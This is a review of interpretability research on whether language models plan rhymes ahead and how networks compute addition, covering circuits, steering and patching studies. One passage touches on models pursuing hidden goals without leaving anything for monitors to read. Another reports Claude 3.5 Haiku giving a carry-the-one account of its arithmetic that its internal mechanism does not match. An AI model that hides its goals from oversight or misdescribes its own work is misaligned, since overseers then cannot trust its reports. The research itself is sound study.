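When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline, the model favoured "habit", and the words leading up to it changed too: "His hunger was a powerful habit". According to an attribution graph for the word "like" in the original line, the wording changed because the "rabbit" features had promoted features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". So the model had stored its last word in advance and also used it to choose the words leading up to it.

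The researchers also tested whether the location of the intervention mattered. They suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" while injecting one for "green", taken from another poem, and repeated this at one token after another. In the single poem they tested, the final word changed only when they intervened at the newline.

Finally, they injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. After a first line ending in "light", it had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme with "light" but leads naturally to "green". One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal at least as much as the word.

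The 70 per cent figure describes what the model does when researchers supply the last word, not how often it picks one in advance on its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Their learned features may have missed some planned words, or the model may sometimes improvise.

The human-like hypothesis therefore fit the results better than the researchers' own guess, at least for some poems. The researchers had reasoned from the architecture and overlooked a consequence of how transformers learn. Later positions can read what earlier positions computed, so when training makes "rabbit" more likely at the end of a line, it also adjusts any computation at the line break that helped produce it. A model that outputs one word at a time can still learn to compute things it will need later. However, the experiments support only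 part of what a poet might report. Two candidates were active at the newline, but there is no evidence that the model compared them or chose one before it began the line.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) have since found a representation of "rabbit" in a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, they trained one language model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. When they gave Opus 4.6 the carrot line, the description at the newline mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and the carrots with cheese, then steered the model with the difference between the activations rebuilt from the original and edited descriptions. With enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became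 the most common endings, but this worked only about half the time, and some of the results were incoherent, including a mouse "in a house of a cat".

### Information that happens to be useful later

A year before the couplet study, Wilson Wu, John Morris and Lionel Levine asked whether models think ahead as human speakers do, in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024). They distinguished two reasons why a model's activity might contain information about later words. In pre-caching, the model computes something to help with a later word, even though it doesn't help with the next one. With breadcrumbs, whatever the model computes for the next word also happens to be useful later. They found little pre-caching in models the size of GPT-2, but more in larger ones.

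*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) supports the breadcrumbs explanation for Gemma 2. The researchers trained a linear map to predict tokens several places ahead from the model's activations. The map relied less on pre-cached features than on features that helped predict the next token. How far ahead a model encodes tokens also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on strings from an artificial grammar mostly encoded the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths encoded tokens much further ahead.

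Being able to predict a later word from a model's activity is weak evidence that the model planned it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future outputs, but the task doesn't require planning. All the studies below therefore use interventions, though they differ in which effects they require as evidence of planning.

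### Improvising the same couplet

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned the contrast between planning and improvisation into a test for individual features. A feature counts as planning for a later word if it meets two conditions. First, the word must be among those the feature promotes most strongly. Second, subtracting the feature at an earlier position must change the next token and at least one token after that, and remove the later word from the output. If subtracting the feature has an effect only immediately before the word, the model counts as improvising.

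They gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, and it replied with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". None of its features passed the test. Features for the sound of the ending and features for compulsion (as in "had to grab") combined to produce "habit" only at the end of the line, much as Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The same small model did plan when writing code. Nainani and colleagues studied 60 short programming tasks that it could solve and classified 24 of them, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. One task was to sort a list of records by their second entry. In Python, the instruction to use that entry comes after a comma, and the entry is numbered 1 because counting starts at zero. When the researchers subtracted features for "1" before the model wrote the comma, it closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its tests.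 The version of the model without instruction training solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones.

Another of their examples suggests that a feature can pass this test without being a plan. The task was to compute tetrahedral numbers, whose formula contains n + 2. Nainani and colleagues traced the plan for this "2" back to the word "find" in the instructions. But "find" comes before the description of what to find, and a transformer's activity at one position can't depend on later text. Subtracting the feature affects the program, but the feature can't represent a decision about this formula.

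### Steering 23 models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, wanted a method simple enough to use on many models. They divide planning into a forward part, in which the model represents properties of a later word, and a backward part, in which it uses that representation to choose the words before it. They collected first lines from ten rhyme families, such as lines that rhyme with "pain" and lines that rhyme with "sick". To steer from family $A$ to family $B$, they added the vector

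$$s_{A\to B}=1.5\,(\bar h_B-\bar h_A)$$

to the residual stream at one token, where $\bar h_A$ and $\bar h_B$ are the model's average activations at that token over first lines from each family.

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all of them, and most produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one. After a line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They conclude that implicit planning is universal and begins in smaller models than researchers had thought.

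However, this intervention would also affect a model that improvises. Such a model might select a rhyme only at the end of the second line, based on the last word of the first. Changing the sound represented at that earlier word would then change the rhyme even though the model had not planned it, so evidence of planning has to come from the words between the two rhyming words.

Maar and colleagues tested those words as well. They deleted the first line and the final word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. In every model, the original rhyme returned more often than chance, even without the first line to rhyme with. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme at a similar rate. This is good evidence that the models prepare for the rhyme in the words before it, but the preparation may start late. In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads accounted for 59 to 93 per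 cent of steering's effect on four couplets. They attended to the end of the first line throughout the second, but usually had little influence on the output until near the end of the second line.

### Lines that don't prepare for their rhymes

Hanna and Ameisen set a similar standard and got a different result. They say a model plans only if it has a representation of a later word or concept that causes the model both to produce it and to write a context suited to it. The second requirement rules out some cases where a model only represents what comes next. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and ablating that representation may stop it from saying "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" with or without that representation, so the example doesn't meet the second requirement.

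They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on 985 first lines. When they steered the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for normal rhyming. To test whether the models prepared for the new rhyme earlier in the second line, they removed the last word from two versions of that line, one written with steering and one without. They then steered the model towards the new rhyme and had it complete each version. It was equally likely to produce the new rhyme in both, so the earlier words of the steered line hadn't made that rhyme more likely.

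The circuits they found explain this result. Qwen-3 writes most of the second line with little regard for the rhyme. Near the end, features that represent the approaching line ending make it attend back to the first line and retrieve the sound. In a small minority of couplets, the larger models also have features for a particular word that seem to prepare a short phrase such as "in the night".

Both studies included Qwen-3 models, so they disagree about the facts as well as the definition. This may be because their tests differ in sensitivity. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and steered the model while it chose the last word, so the model had information about a rhyme whatever the second line contained. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so any remaining preference for a rhyme had to come from the second. They also steered with averages over whole rhyme families, whereas Hanna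 and Ameisen used features selected by a rule that they say misses a fair number of rhyme features. Researchers could settle this with fairly little work by running both tests on the same set of lines.

### Where the rhyme is stored

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) distinguish information a probe can read from information the model uses. They say a position has a "planning-compatible representation" if a probe can predict the coming rhyme word much better from there than from other positions. They call a position a "causally active planning site" if patching in activations from a poem with a different rhyme makes the model switch to that rhyme.

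The researchers tested three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, probes could predict the rhyme word from activations at the newline, typically about eight tokens before the word appeared. On ordinary text, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing common words. The table shows how often the rhyme switched when the researchers patched every layer at once.

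| Model | Switched after patching the last word of line one | Switched after patching the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the newline. In its early layers the rhyme depended on the last word of the first line, but from around layer 30 it depended on the newline instead. Five attention heads that copy information from that word to the newline reproduced about 90 per cent of the effect of patching the newline. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, so the percentages are uncertain, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the others is very large. In the other models, a probe could read information that patching showed they didn't use, as in the one-layer Othello network.

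Ma and Rui's results are nearly the same as Maar and colleagues', though their conclusion sounds like the opposite of Maar and colleagues' claim that planning is universal. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the last word worked in every model, while steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-3-27B and Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test. The two groups disagree about whether changing the sound at the last word is enough to show a plan.

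The newline result may not show a plan either. Copying the sound of a word to the next token would be just as useful to a model that picks its rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line. Ma and Rui didn't test whether the stored rhyme affects the words before the rhyming word, and that effect was the strongest evidence of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### A replication and its correction

In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (April 2026), Jacopin reported replicating the location test on two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one poem the natural rhyme was with "about", and Jacopin injected a feature for "around" at each position in turn. The probability of "around" stayed at roughly one in twenty million except at one position, where it jumped to 46 per cent.

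But that position was the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme word. Adding a direction that promotes a word there will make the model more likely to choose that word, whether or not it plans ahead. According to a correction in July, intervening at the newline, the position that mattered in Claude 3.5 Haiku, has no such effect in these models.

In a September follow-up, *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested four models with up to 2.6 billion parameters and let three of them write a whole line after steering at the newline. In Gemma 2 2B, the intervention strongly affected the next word but didn't redirect the rhyme. The injected "around" became the first word in 703 of 720 lines, and a typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", still ended with the poem's original rhyme.

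The choice of features may partly explain these results. Jacopin selected features by the words they promote in the output, whereas Lindsey and colleagues traced theirs back from a finished line. Jacopin's features are well suited to changing the next token but might miss a representation of a word that comes much later. To get around this, Jacopin also patched the newline's entire activity between pairs of poems that were identical up to that point except for one rhyme word. In Gemma 2 2B, the only model tested this way, only 11 of 1,260 lines switched to the other rhyme, compared with 4 without patching, a difference that could easily be chance. Jacopin interprets the results as limiting where the original finding applies, not as refuting it, which seems fair because the models are far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku.

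### The "an" in "an accountant"

A simpler example from Hanna and Ameisen makes the definitions easier to compare. After the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word should be "an", but only because the word after it is "accountant". Qwen-3 models with up to 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a" on such prompts. The 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80 per cent of the "an" cases right.

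In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for accountants were active at "is" and promoted features for saying "a" or "an". Setting features like these to zero made the model worse at choosing "an", and multiplying them by five corrected many of the mistakes, including those of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Neither intervention had much effect where "a" was correct, probably because models choose "a" by default. Hanna and Ameisen also checked whether the accountant features just happen to point in a direction that promotes "an". When they froze all the other features, so that the accountant features could affect the output only directly, the effects were much weaker.

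The model might have learned "an accountant" as a single unit, in which case choosing "an" is just the start of saying it. Hanna and Ameisen address this possibility with sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the verb has to be "is" because the number will be 1. It's hard to see "is 1" as a unit of vocabulary. Smaller models could work out the number but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

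| Study | Requirement | Is choosing "an" because of "accountant" planning? |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues (pre-caching) | The model computes something for a later word that doesn't help with the next one | No, because "accountant" helps the model choose "an", which is the next word |
| Nainani and colleagues | Subtracting a feature for the later word removes that word, changes the next token and changes a token in between | No, because there is no token between "an" and "accountant" |
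| Maar and colleagues | A representation of the later word's properties shapes the words before it | Yes |
| Hanna and Ameisen | A representation causes both the later word and a context that suits it | Yes |
| Ma and Rui (planning site) | Patching activity at a position redirects the later word | Yes, if patching in another profession changes the noun, even if the article is then wrong |

Ma and Rui wrote their definition for rhymes, so applying it to professions stretches it a little. Nainani and colleagues' wording excludes examples like this one, though probably not intentionally. Wu and colleagues' answer reflects a more serious difference. A model that represents "accountant" because it uses the word for its current prediction is not preparing for the future in the way that a model storing a rhyme is.

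Maar and colleagues ran a similar test with questions whose answers were nouns such as "eye" and "heart". In all 23 models, steering towards the other noun at the question mark changed how often the answers used "a" rather than "an". This is compatible with Hanna and Ameisen's finding that small models default to "a", because steering can shift a model's preference for an article even if the model can't choose the right one unaided.

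### How far ahead people plan when they speak

English speakers need to know how the next word begins to choose between "a" and "an", though few would say that they plan the word "accountant" before saying "an". Slips of the tongue show that speakers often have later sounds ready. Victoria Fromkin's 1971 study of speech errors includes a speaker who meant to say "a current argument" and said "an arrent curgument". The "c" sound had moved from "current" to "argument", and the article had changed to match, presumably without a conscious decision by the speaker.

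Laboratory studies suggest that how far ahead people plan varies a good deal. In 1996 Antje Meyer asked people to name pairs of pictured objects while they heard distracting words. Distractors related in meaning to the second object delayed the start of speech, but distractors related in sound had their usual effect only when they sounded like the first object's name. People seemed to have chosen the second noun before they started talking, but not yet prepared its sound.

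In 2002, Fernanda Ferreira and Benjamin Swets had people answer sums in full sentences. Without time pressure, people took longer to start speaking when the sums were harder but didn't speak more slowly, which suggests that they finished the calculation first. With a deadline, they started sooner and did some of the calculation while speaking. In 2016, Mathias Barthel and colleagues found that people in conversation start planning a reply as soon as they have enough information, even if the other person is still talking.

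Saying that a model plans "like a human" could mean many things. Choosing "an" to fit the next word resembles something speakers do without noticing, so introspection is unlikely to have suggested looking for it. A poet can write a couplet slowly and deliberately, trying out rhymes and crossing out lines. A model can't cross anything out as it writes, so a poet who chooses the rhyme first and a model that represents "rabbit" at the newline may have little else in common. Small models that retrieve the rhyme near the end of the line are perhaps closer to people speaking under time pressure.

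### What the word "planning" adds

In everyday use, planning usually means having a goal before acting, weighing alternatives, working out the steps and being aware of doing so. These normally go together in people, but a network can do some without the others. Claude 3.5 Haiku represented a line's last word early and wrote towards it, and two candidates were active, but nobody has shown that it weighed them. Qwen-3 with 14 billion parameters chooses an article to suit the noun that follows, but seldom builds a line towards its rhyme. Gemma-3-27B moves information about the rhyme to the newline, perhaps only because that is a convenient place to store it. None of these experiments tests whether the model is aware of planning.

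The everyday word "planning" accounts for most of the apparent conflict between "universal" planning and planning in one open model, because the two studies largely agree about what happens when researchers intervene. It doesn't explain the disagreement over whether Qwen-3's lines lead up to their rhymes, or why Claude 3.5 Haiku planned a couplet that Gemma-2-2B improvised. Model size is the obvious candidate for the difference between Haiku and Gemma, though the two also differ in training. Outside researchers can't repeat the original experiment because Anthropic hasn't released Haiku's parameters.

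Hanna and Ameisen suggest a reason why planning might appear only in larger models. During training, a model always receives the real preceding text, whatever it predicted. If it wrongly predicts "a", it is still given "an" before it predicts "accountant", so it never has to continue from its own mistake. Preparing for later words therefore helps only modestly, and a small model may do better to use its limited capacity for other things. They add that training a model on its own outputs could encourage planning more strongly.

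They also connect their work to the fear that a model could pursue a hidden goal without writing anything down for monitors to read. The longest plan in any of the couplet experiments covers a single line of verse, and a model that prepares a rhyme need not have any goal that lasts beyond the poem. Hearing that planning is universal in language models might therefore alarm someone with that fear more than these experiments justify.

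## Step-by-step reconstructions of arithmetic

To add 36 and 59 on paper, most people add the ones to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Schools teach this as a definite procedure, so researchers can describe quite precisely what they would expect in a network that adds the same way. It would represent the digits separately, represent the carry, and finish the tens after the ones.

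GPT-J and Llama 3.1, two of the language models discussed below, turn 36 into a single token, so they don't receive a 3 and a 6. Even before any experiments, this was a reason to doubt that they add digit by digit. Someone imagining how they would do the sum themselves is unlikely to wonder whether the model receives separate digits. The most complete reconstructions, however, come from much smaller networks that learned a single kind of sum.

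### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 113, where counting returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 is 7. A person would probably add normally and subtract 113 if the result was too big. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It soon memorised the training pairs but failed on the others until after about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100 per cent.

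The network places each number on a circle. For a chosen frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the angles of the two numbers, the attention and MLP layers combine them using identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$$
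$$\sin(\alpha+\beta)=\sin\alpha\cos\beta+\cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

This gives the angle of the sum, and because angles repeat after a full turn, the result is automatically modulo 113. The last step scores each possible answer $c$ by roughly a weighted sum of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over the frequencies. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct.

The main network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). One would not be enough, because a wrong answer can score almost as high as the correct one. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 gets a cosine of 0.998, while the correct answer gets 1. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer gets −0.990. If all five frequencies had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 in total and this wrong answer about 1.4.

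Nanda and colleagues found the method by noticing that activity throughout the network rose and fell at regular intervals as the inputs increased. Of the 512 MLP neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing those neurons with their formulas left the accuracy unchanged and raised the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) by only 3 per cent. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output seriously harmed performance, but removing nearly everything else lowered the loss by 70 per cent.

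The late jump in accuracy is called "grokking", after a science-fiction word for understanding something completely. The researchers measured how well the five frequencies worked on their own throughout training, and found that the circuit formed gradually, between roughly 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data. Accuracy on new pairs jumped afterwards, while a penalty on large parameters was removing the memorised answers. Anyone who interpreted the jump through the human experience of sudden insight would have looked for the circuit's origin too late in training.

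### The clock and the pizza

In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues named this algorithm the Clock and described a rival, the Pizza, in similar networks. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, set out the difference. Both circuits put the two numbers on a circle. The Clock then adds the angles, while the Pizza takes the point halfway between the two positions:

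$$\tfrac12(E_a+E_b)=\cos\!\Big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big)\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

Here $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the two positions. Their midpoint lies along the line for half the sum, and later steps double the angle. On a clock face, the point midway between 1 and 5 lies in the direction of 3, and doubling 3 gives 6. The method fails for 3 and 9, whose midpoint is the centre of the clock and has no direction. Using several frequencies helps, because two numbers opposite each other on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

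Whether a transformer learns the Clock or the Pizza circuit depends on training settings, including how freely attention can vary. Zhong and colleagues found both in one network. So a researcher who had correctly worked out the Clock in one transformer could be wrong to assume that a very similar one uses it too.

McCracken and colleagues argue that the two circuits are versions of the same abstract algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. According to the theorem, a number from 0 to 90 is determined by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13, since 91 is 7 × 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. In the networks' looser version, each group of neurons narrows the answer to numbers near each other on its own circle, and only the right answer fits every group. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed to separate the right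 answer from the others by a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their trained networks followed that pattern.

They compare this to breadth-first search, a method of exploring a network. Programmers call it by the same name even when they implement it with different data structures. The comparison is reasonable, but the Clock and the Pizza still compute different things at intermediate steps, and anyone planning to intervene there would need to know which one the model uses.

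Using the wrong mathematics can also make a simple mechanism look complicated. After the success with addition, researchers applied the same Fourier analysis to networks that multiply modulo a prime, and found every frequency present at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this apparent complexity to the analysis. Modulo 7, every number except 0 is a power of 3, so numbers can be multiplied by adding their exponents. Since 2 is $3^2$ and 4 is $3^4$, their product is $3^6$, which is 1. When the researchers reordered the numbers by exponent, only a few frequencies stood out, and the network turned out to be running the clock algorithm on the exponents. The misleading guess came from an earlier interpretability result rather than from introspection.

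### Two accounts of the same shuffle

Permutations are a harder kind of arithmetic because the order in which they are applied matters. A shuffle of five people in five seats specifies where each person moves. The network receives two shuffles and must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as applying both in order. There are 120 possible shuffles, which together form the group mathematicians call $S_5$.

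Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks with one hidden layer combine two shuffles by matrix multiplication. On their account, the network stores a matrix for each shuffle, multiplies the two matrices, and picks the shuffle whose matrix matches the product. This extends the Clock naturally, since a rotation can also be written as a matrix.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, copied the set-up exactly but found no evidence of matrix multiplication, apart from a trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. Most neurons took only a few distinct values, which corresponded to sets of shuffles with something in common (cosets), such as all those that move the person in seat 1 to seat 5.

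Suppose a neuron in their circuit checks whether two shuffles move the person in seat 1 to seat 5. The first shuffle moves that person to an intermediate seat, and the neuron receives a number that stands for that seat. The second shuffle moves someone to seat 5, and the neuron receives minus the number for the seat that person came from. If the two seats are the same, the numbers cancel and the neuron doesn't fire. So if the neuron fires, the person in seat 1 didn't end up in seat 5. Twenty-five such checks are enough to identify any shuffle.

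The evidence looked strong. In 126 of 128 networks, removing the neurons that didn't fit the pattern left accuracy unchanged. Reversing the sign of one input's numbers reduced accuracy to zero, but reversing both had no effect, as expected under the cancellation explanation. A neuron misses half of the mismatches because it ignores negative totals, so Stander and colleagues made the neurons use the absolute value of the total instead. The network performed even better, although it had never trained with this change.

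Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons work together. In their account, the network does use the matrices, which act on a small set of vectors that each shuffle only rearranges. For $S_5$, these can be five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. This explains why networks learn one kind of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another, which the first study had left open. The common kind needs at least 25 neurons and the rare kind at least 100.

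They also wanted a stricter test than ablation, so they turned each explanation into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy without trying every input. A good explanation lets the program skip most of the checking. The coset explanation gave a guaranteed minimum of 0 per cent for all 100 networks they trained. Their own explanation gave at least 95 per cent for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to check every input, and close to zero for around half. They examined the failures and found that many of those networks did depart from the proposed structure.

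A poor guarantee doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong, since translating it into a program may waste information. More worryingly, when Wu and colleagues repeated some of the coset interventions on a network where the coset account could not be true, the results went in the same direction as before. Such interventions can refute an explanation, but an explanation that passes them has weaker support than it seems.

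These accounts all came from group theory, not from asking how a person would do the task. The one that a person could most easily act out, by following somebody from seat to seat, was incomplete. Careful researchers disagreed about a network with one hidden layer and a fully understood task, so it is not surprising that accounts of addition in language models also differ.

### A helix in three language models

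In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for the Clock in models that had learned arithmetic from ordinary text. They gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent right.

In GPT-J, the activity for successive numbers repeated with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and also drifted steadily in one direction as the numbers grew. A circle combined with a steady drift makes a helix. Their "generalised helix" has four circles and one line, so it describes the activity for a number $a$ using nine quantities:

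$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\qquad\text{for } T=2,\,5,\,10,\,100$$

The researchers chose the period 100 partly because it was prominent in the data and partly because people count in base 10. The second reason draws on human habit, but it is defensible because the models learned from text that writes numbers in base 10. Their choice to analyse the numbers from 0 to 360 was less obvious. When they included 361, the period of 2 vanished from the initial analysis. They report this as a limitation and rely on later experiments to show that the model uses that period.

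The researchers tested the helix with activation patching. They ran a model on one sum, replaced the activity at the first number with the helix's approximation of the activity for a different number, and measured how much this raised the score of the correct answer for the new number. For comparison, they also patched in the model's real activity and an approximation of the same size from principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the nine directions in which the activity varies most. The table gives the largest effect at any layer of GPT-J.

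| Task | Real activity | PCA | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| $a-23$ | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| Whether $a$ is odd or even | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| $a$ divided by 5, ignoring the remainder | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $a\times1.5$ | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| Solve $x-a=0$ | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

The helix beats PCA on addition and subtraction, so it probably captures much of what the model uses for those tasks. A helix fitted to the same numbers in a random order had no effect, so the formula probably isn't just flexible enough to fit anything. But the helix does worse than PCA on the last three tasks, so the model's activity must contain something about numbers that the helix's four circles and line leave out. The equation is the oddest of the three, because solving it only requires the model to repeat the number.

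Kantamneni and Tegmark traced how GPT-J adds two numbers. A few attention heads copy the helices for both numbers to the last position, MLP layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. The researchers couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices into one, but they suspect it uses trigonometric identities. The helix for the sum explained less in Llama, the most accurate of the three models, and they think Llama probably uses modified algorithms.

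They also looked at GPT-J's mistakes to test whether it adds the way people learn to at school. When it gave a wrong number, the number was exactly 10 too low in 45.7 per cent of cases and 10 too high in another 27.9 per cent. Forgotten carries, the cause people would suspect from their own schooling, don't seem to explain this pattern. If they did, answers that were 10 too low should be especially common when the ones digits add up to 10 or more, and they weren't.

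*The Shape of Addition* (2026) keeps the schoolbook idea of a carry but treats it as a continuous quantity rather than something that is either there or not. It proposes that models represent a "carry potential", which they round, with some noise, when they produce a digit.

### 36 + 59 on four clocks

On a clock with a period of 10, each unit is 36 degrees. After removing full turns, the number 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, or 180 after removing a full turn, which is the position of 5. The other clocks work the same way.

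| Period | Degrees per unit | 36 | 59 | Sum | What the sum shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180 | 0 | 180 | 180 | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 72 | 72 | 288 | 0 | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 36 | 216 | 324 | 180 | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 129.6 | 212.4 | 342 | It is 95, or 95 plus a multiple of 100 |

The last clock, with period 100, already gives the answer, and the straight part of the helix distinguishes 95 from 195. There is no carrying, because no step deals with the tens on their own. The other clocks help correct small errors. Neighbouring answers are only 3.6 degrees apart on the period-100 clock, so a slight inaccuracy would turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the period-10 clock they are ten times further apart. If the period-100 clock pointed to 93 and the period-10 clock pointed to 5, the two together would still give 95.

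This would also explain why GPT-J's most common mistake is to be off by 10. If the large clock's estimate is wrong by more than five, the number nearest that estimate with the right last digit is 10 away from the true answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the model's scores for possible answers rise and fall most strongly with a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and below the right answer also score highly.

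A simpler method would be to store numbers along a line and add the lengths. The researchers tried this with GPT-J's activity, which fits a line very closely ($R^2 = 0.997$). For sums below 100, the method was right less than 20 per cent of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80 per cent of the time. The researchers point out that decimal digits are a set of clocks, with periods of 10, 100 and so on, and that people also use digits instead of slide rules because digits are more accurate.

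### A bag of heuristics

A few months before the helix paper, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) gave a very different description of how language models calculate. The study covered four models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, but focused on Llama 3 8B. Using patching, the researchers found that about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5 per cent) in the second half of the model were enough for nearly all of its arithmetic.

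Nikankin and colleagues then plotted when each of these neurons was active. One neuron active on 226 − 68 responds to subtractions with answers between 150 and 180 and slightly raises the scores of those answers. Others respond when a number is even, or when both numbers fall in some range. Each neuron adds a little to the scores of many answers, and 158 ends up with the highest score. They call this a bag of heuristics, which they contrast with a proper algorithm and a memorised list of sums.

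They sorted 91 per cent of the important neurons into types such as these and switched off one type at a time. Accuracy, initially 95 per cent, fell by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems a type should help with, and by less on other problems. Problems that the model got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons than those it got right, but the neurons gave the correct answer a weaker push.

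The researchers defined the types by looking at the plots and naming the patterns they recognised. They acknowledge this, and suggest that a method for finding the types without human bias would be an improvement. They counted a neuron as an example of a type if the overlap between the two sets of problems was above 60 per cent, a threshold low enough that the neuron could easily be doing something else as well. They could not identify a pattern in the remaining 9 per cent of neurons.

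### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Their attribution graph shows two paths that run in parallel. One estimates the sum by combining features for numbers near 36 and near 60 into a feature for sums near 92. The other uses only the last digits. In that path, a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 promotes answers ending in 5. Together, the two paths produce the answer 95.

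The 6-and-9 feature works like an entry in an addition table, and it is also active in text that isn't written as arithmetic. In a list of academic references, for example, the model has to predict the year volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped the feature for one that adds 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature to add, and that the feature isn't just a record of common sums.

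Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same features as before, with no sign of that procedure. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add in a separate way. Its answer closely matches how people say they add. People can also describe a calculation they didn't carry out, as Siegler and Stern's second-graders did.

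### How far the accounts agree

The explanations based on rotations, heuristics and parallel paths have much in common. All three include something that tracks the last digit exactly and something that tracks the rough size of the answer, and none involves working from right to left. A neuron described as responding to even numbers is also responding to a feature with a period of 2. Nikankin and colleagues accept that some of their heuristics depend on such periodic features, but consider the features only part of the explanation. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons varied with the same periods as the helix.

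*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which studies how Llama handles cyclic concepts, comes closest so far to connecting the heuristics and clock accounts. Llama seems to do ordinary base-10 addition on these tasks, with periods of 2, 5 and 10, rather than use a clock as long as the cycle, as one might expect. The researchers trained probes for those periods on plain sums, then used them to steer the model's answers on the cyclic tasks. They also found a small set of addition neurons that fall into groups by period. If that holds generally, many of the "heuristics" are individual neurons reading from a shared set of clocks.

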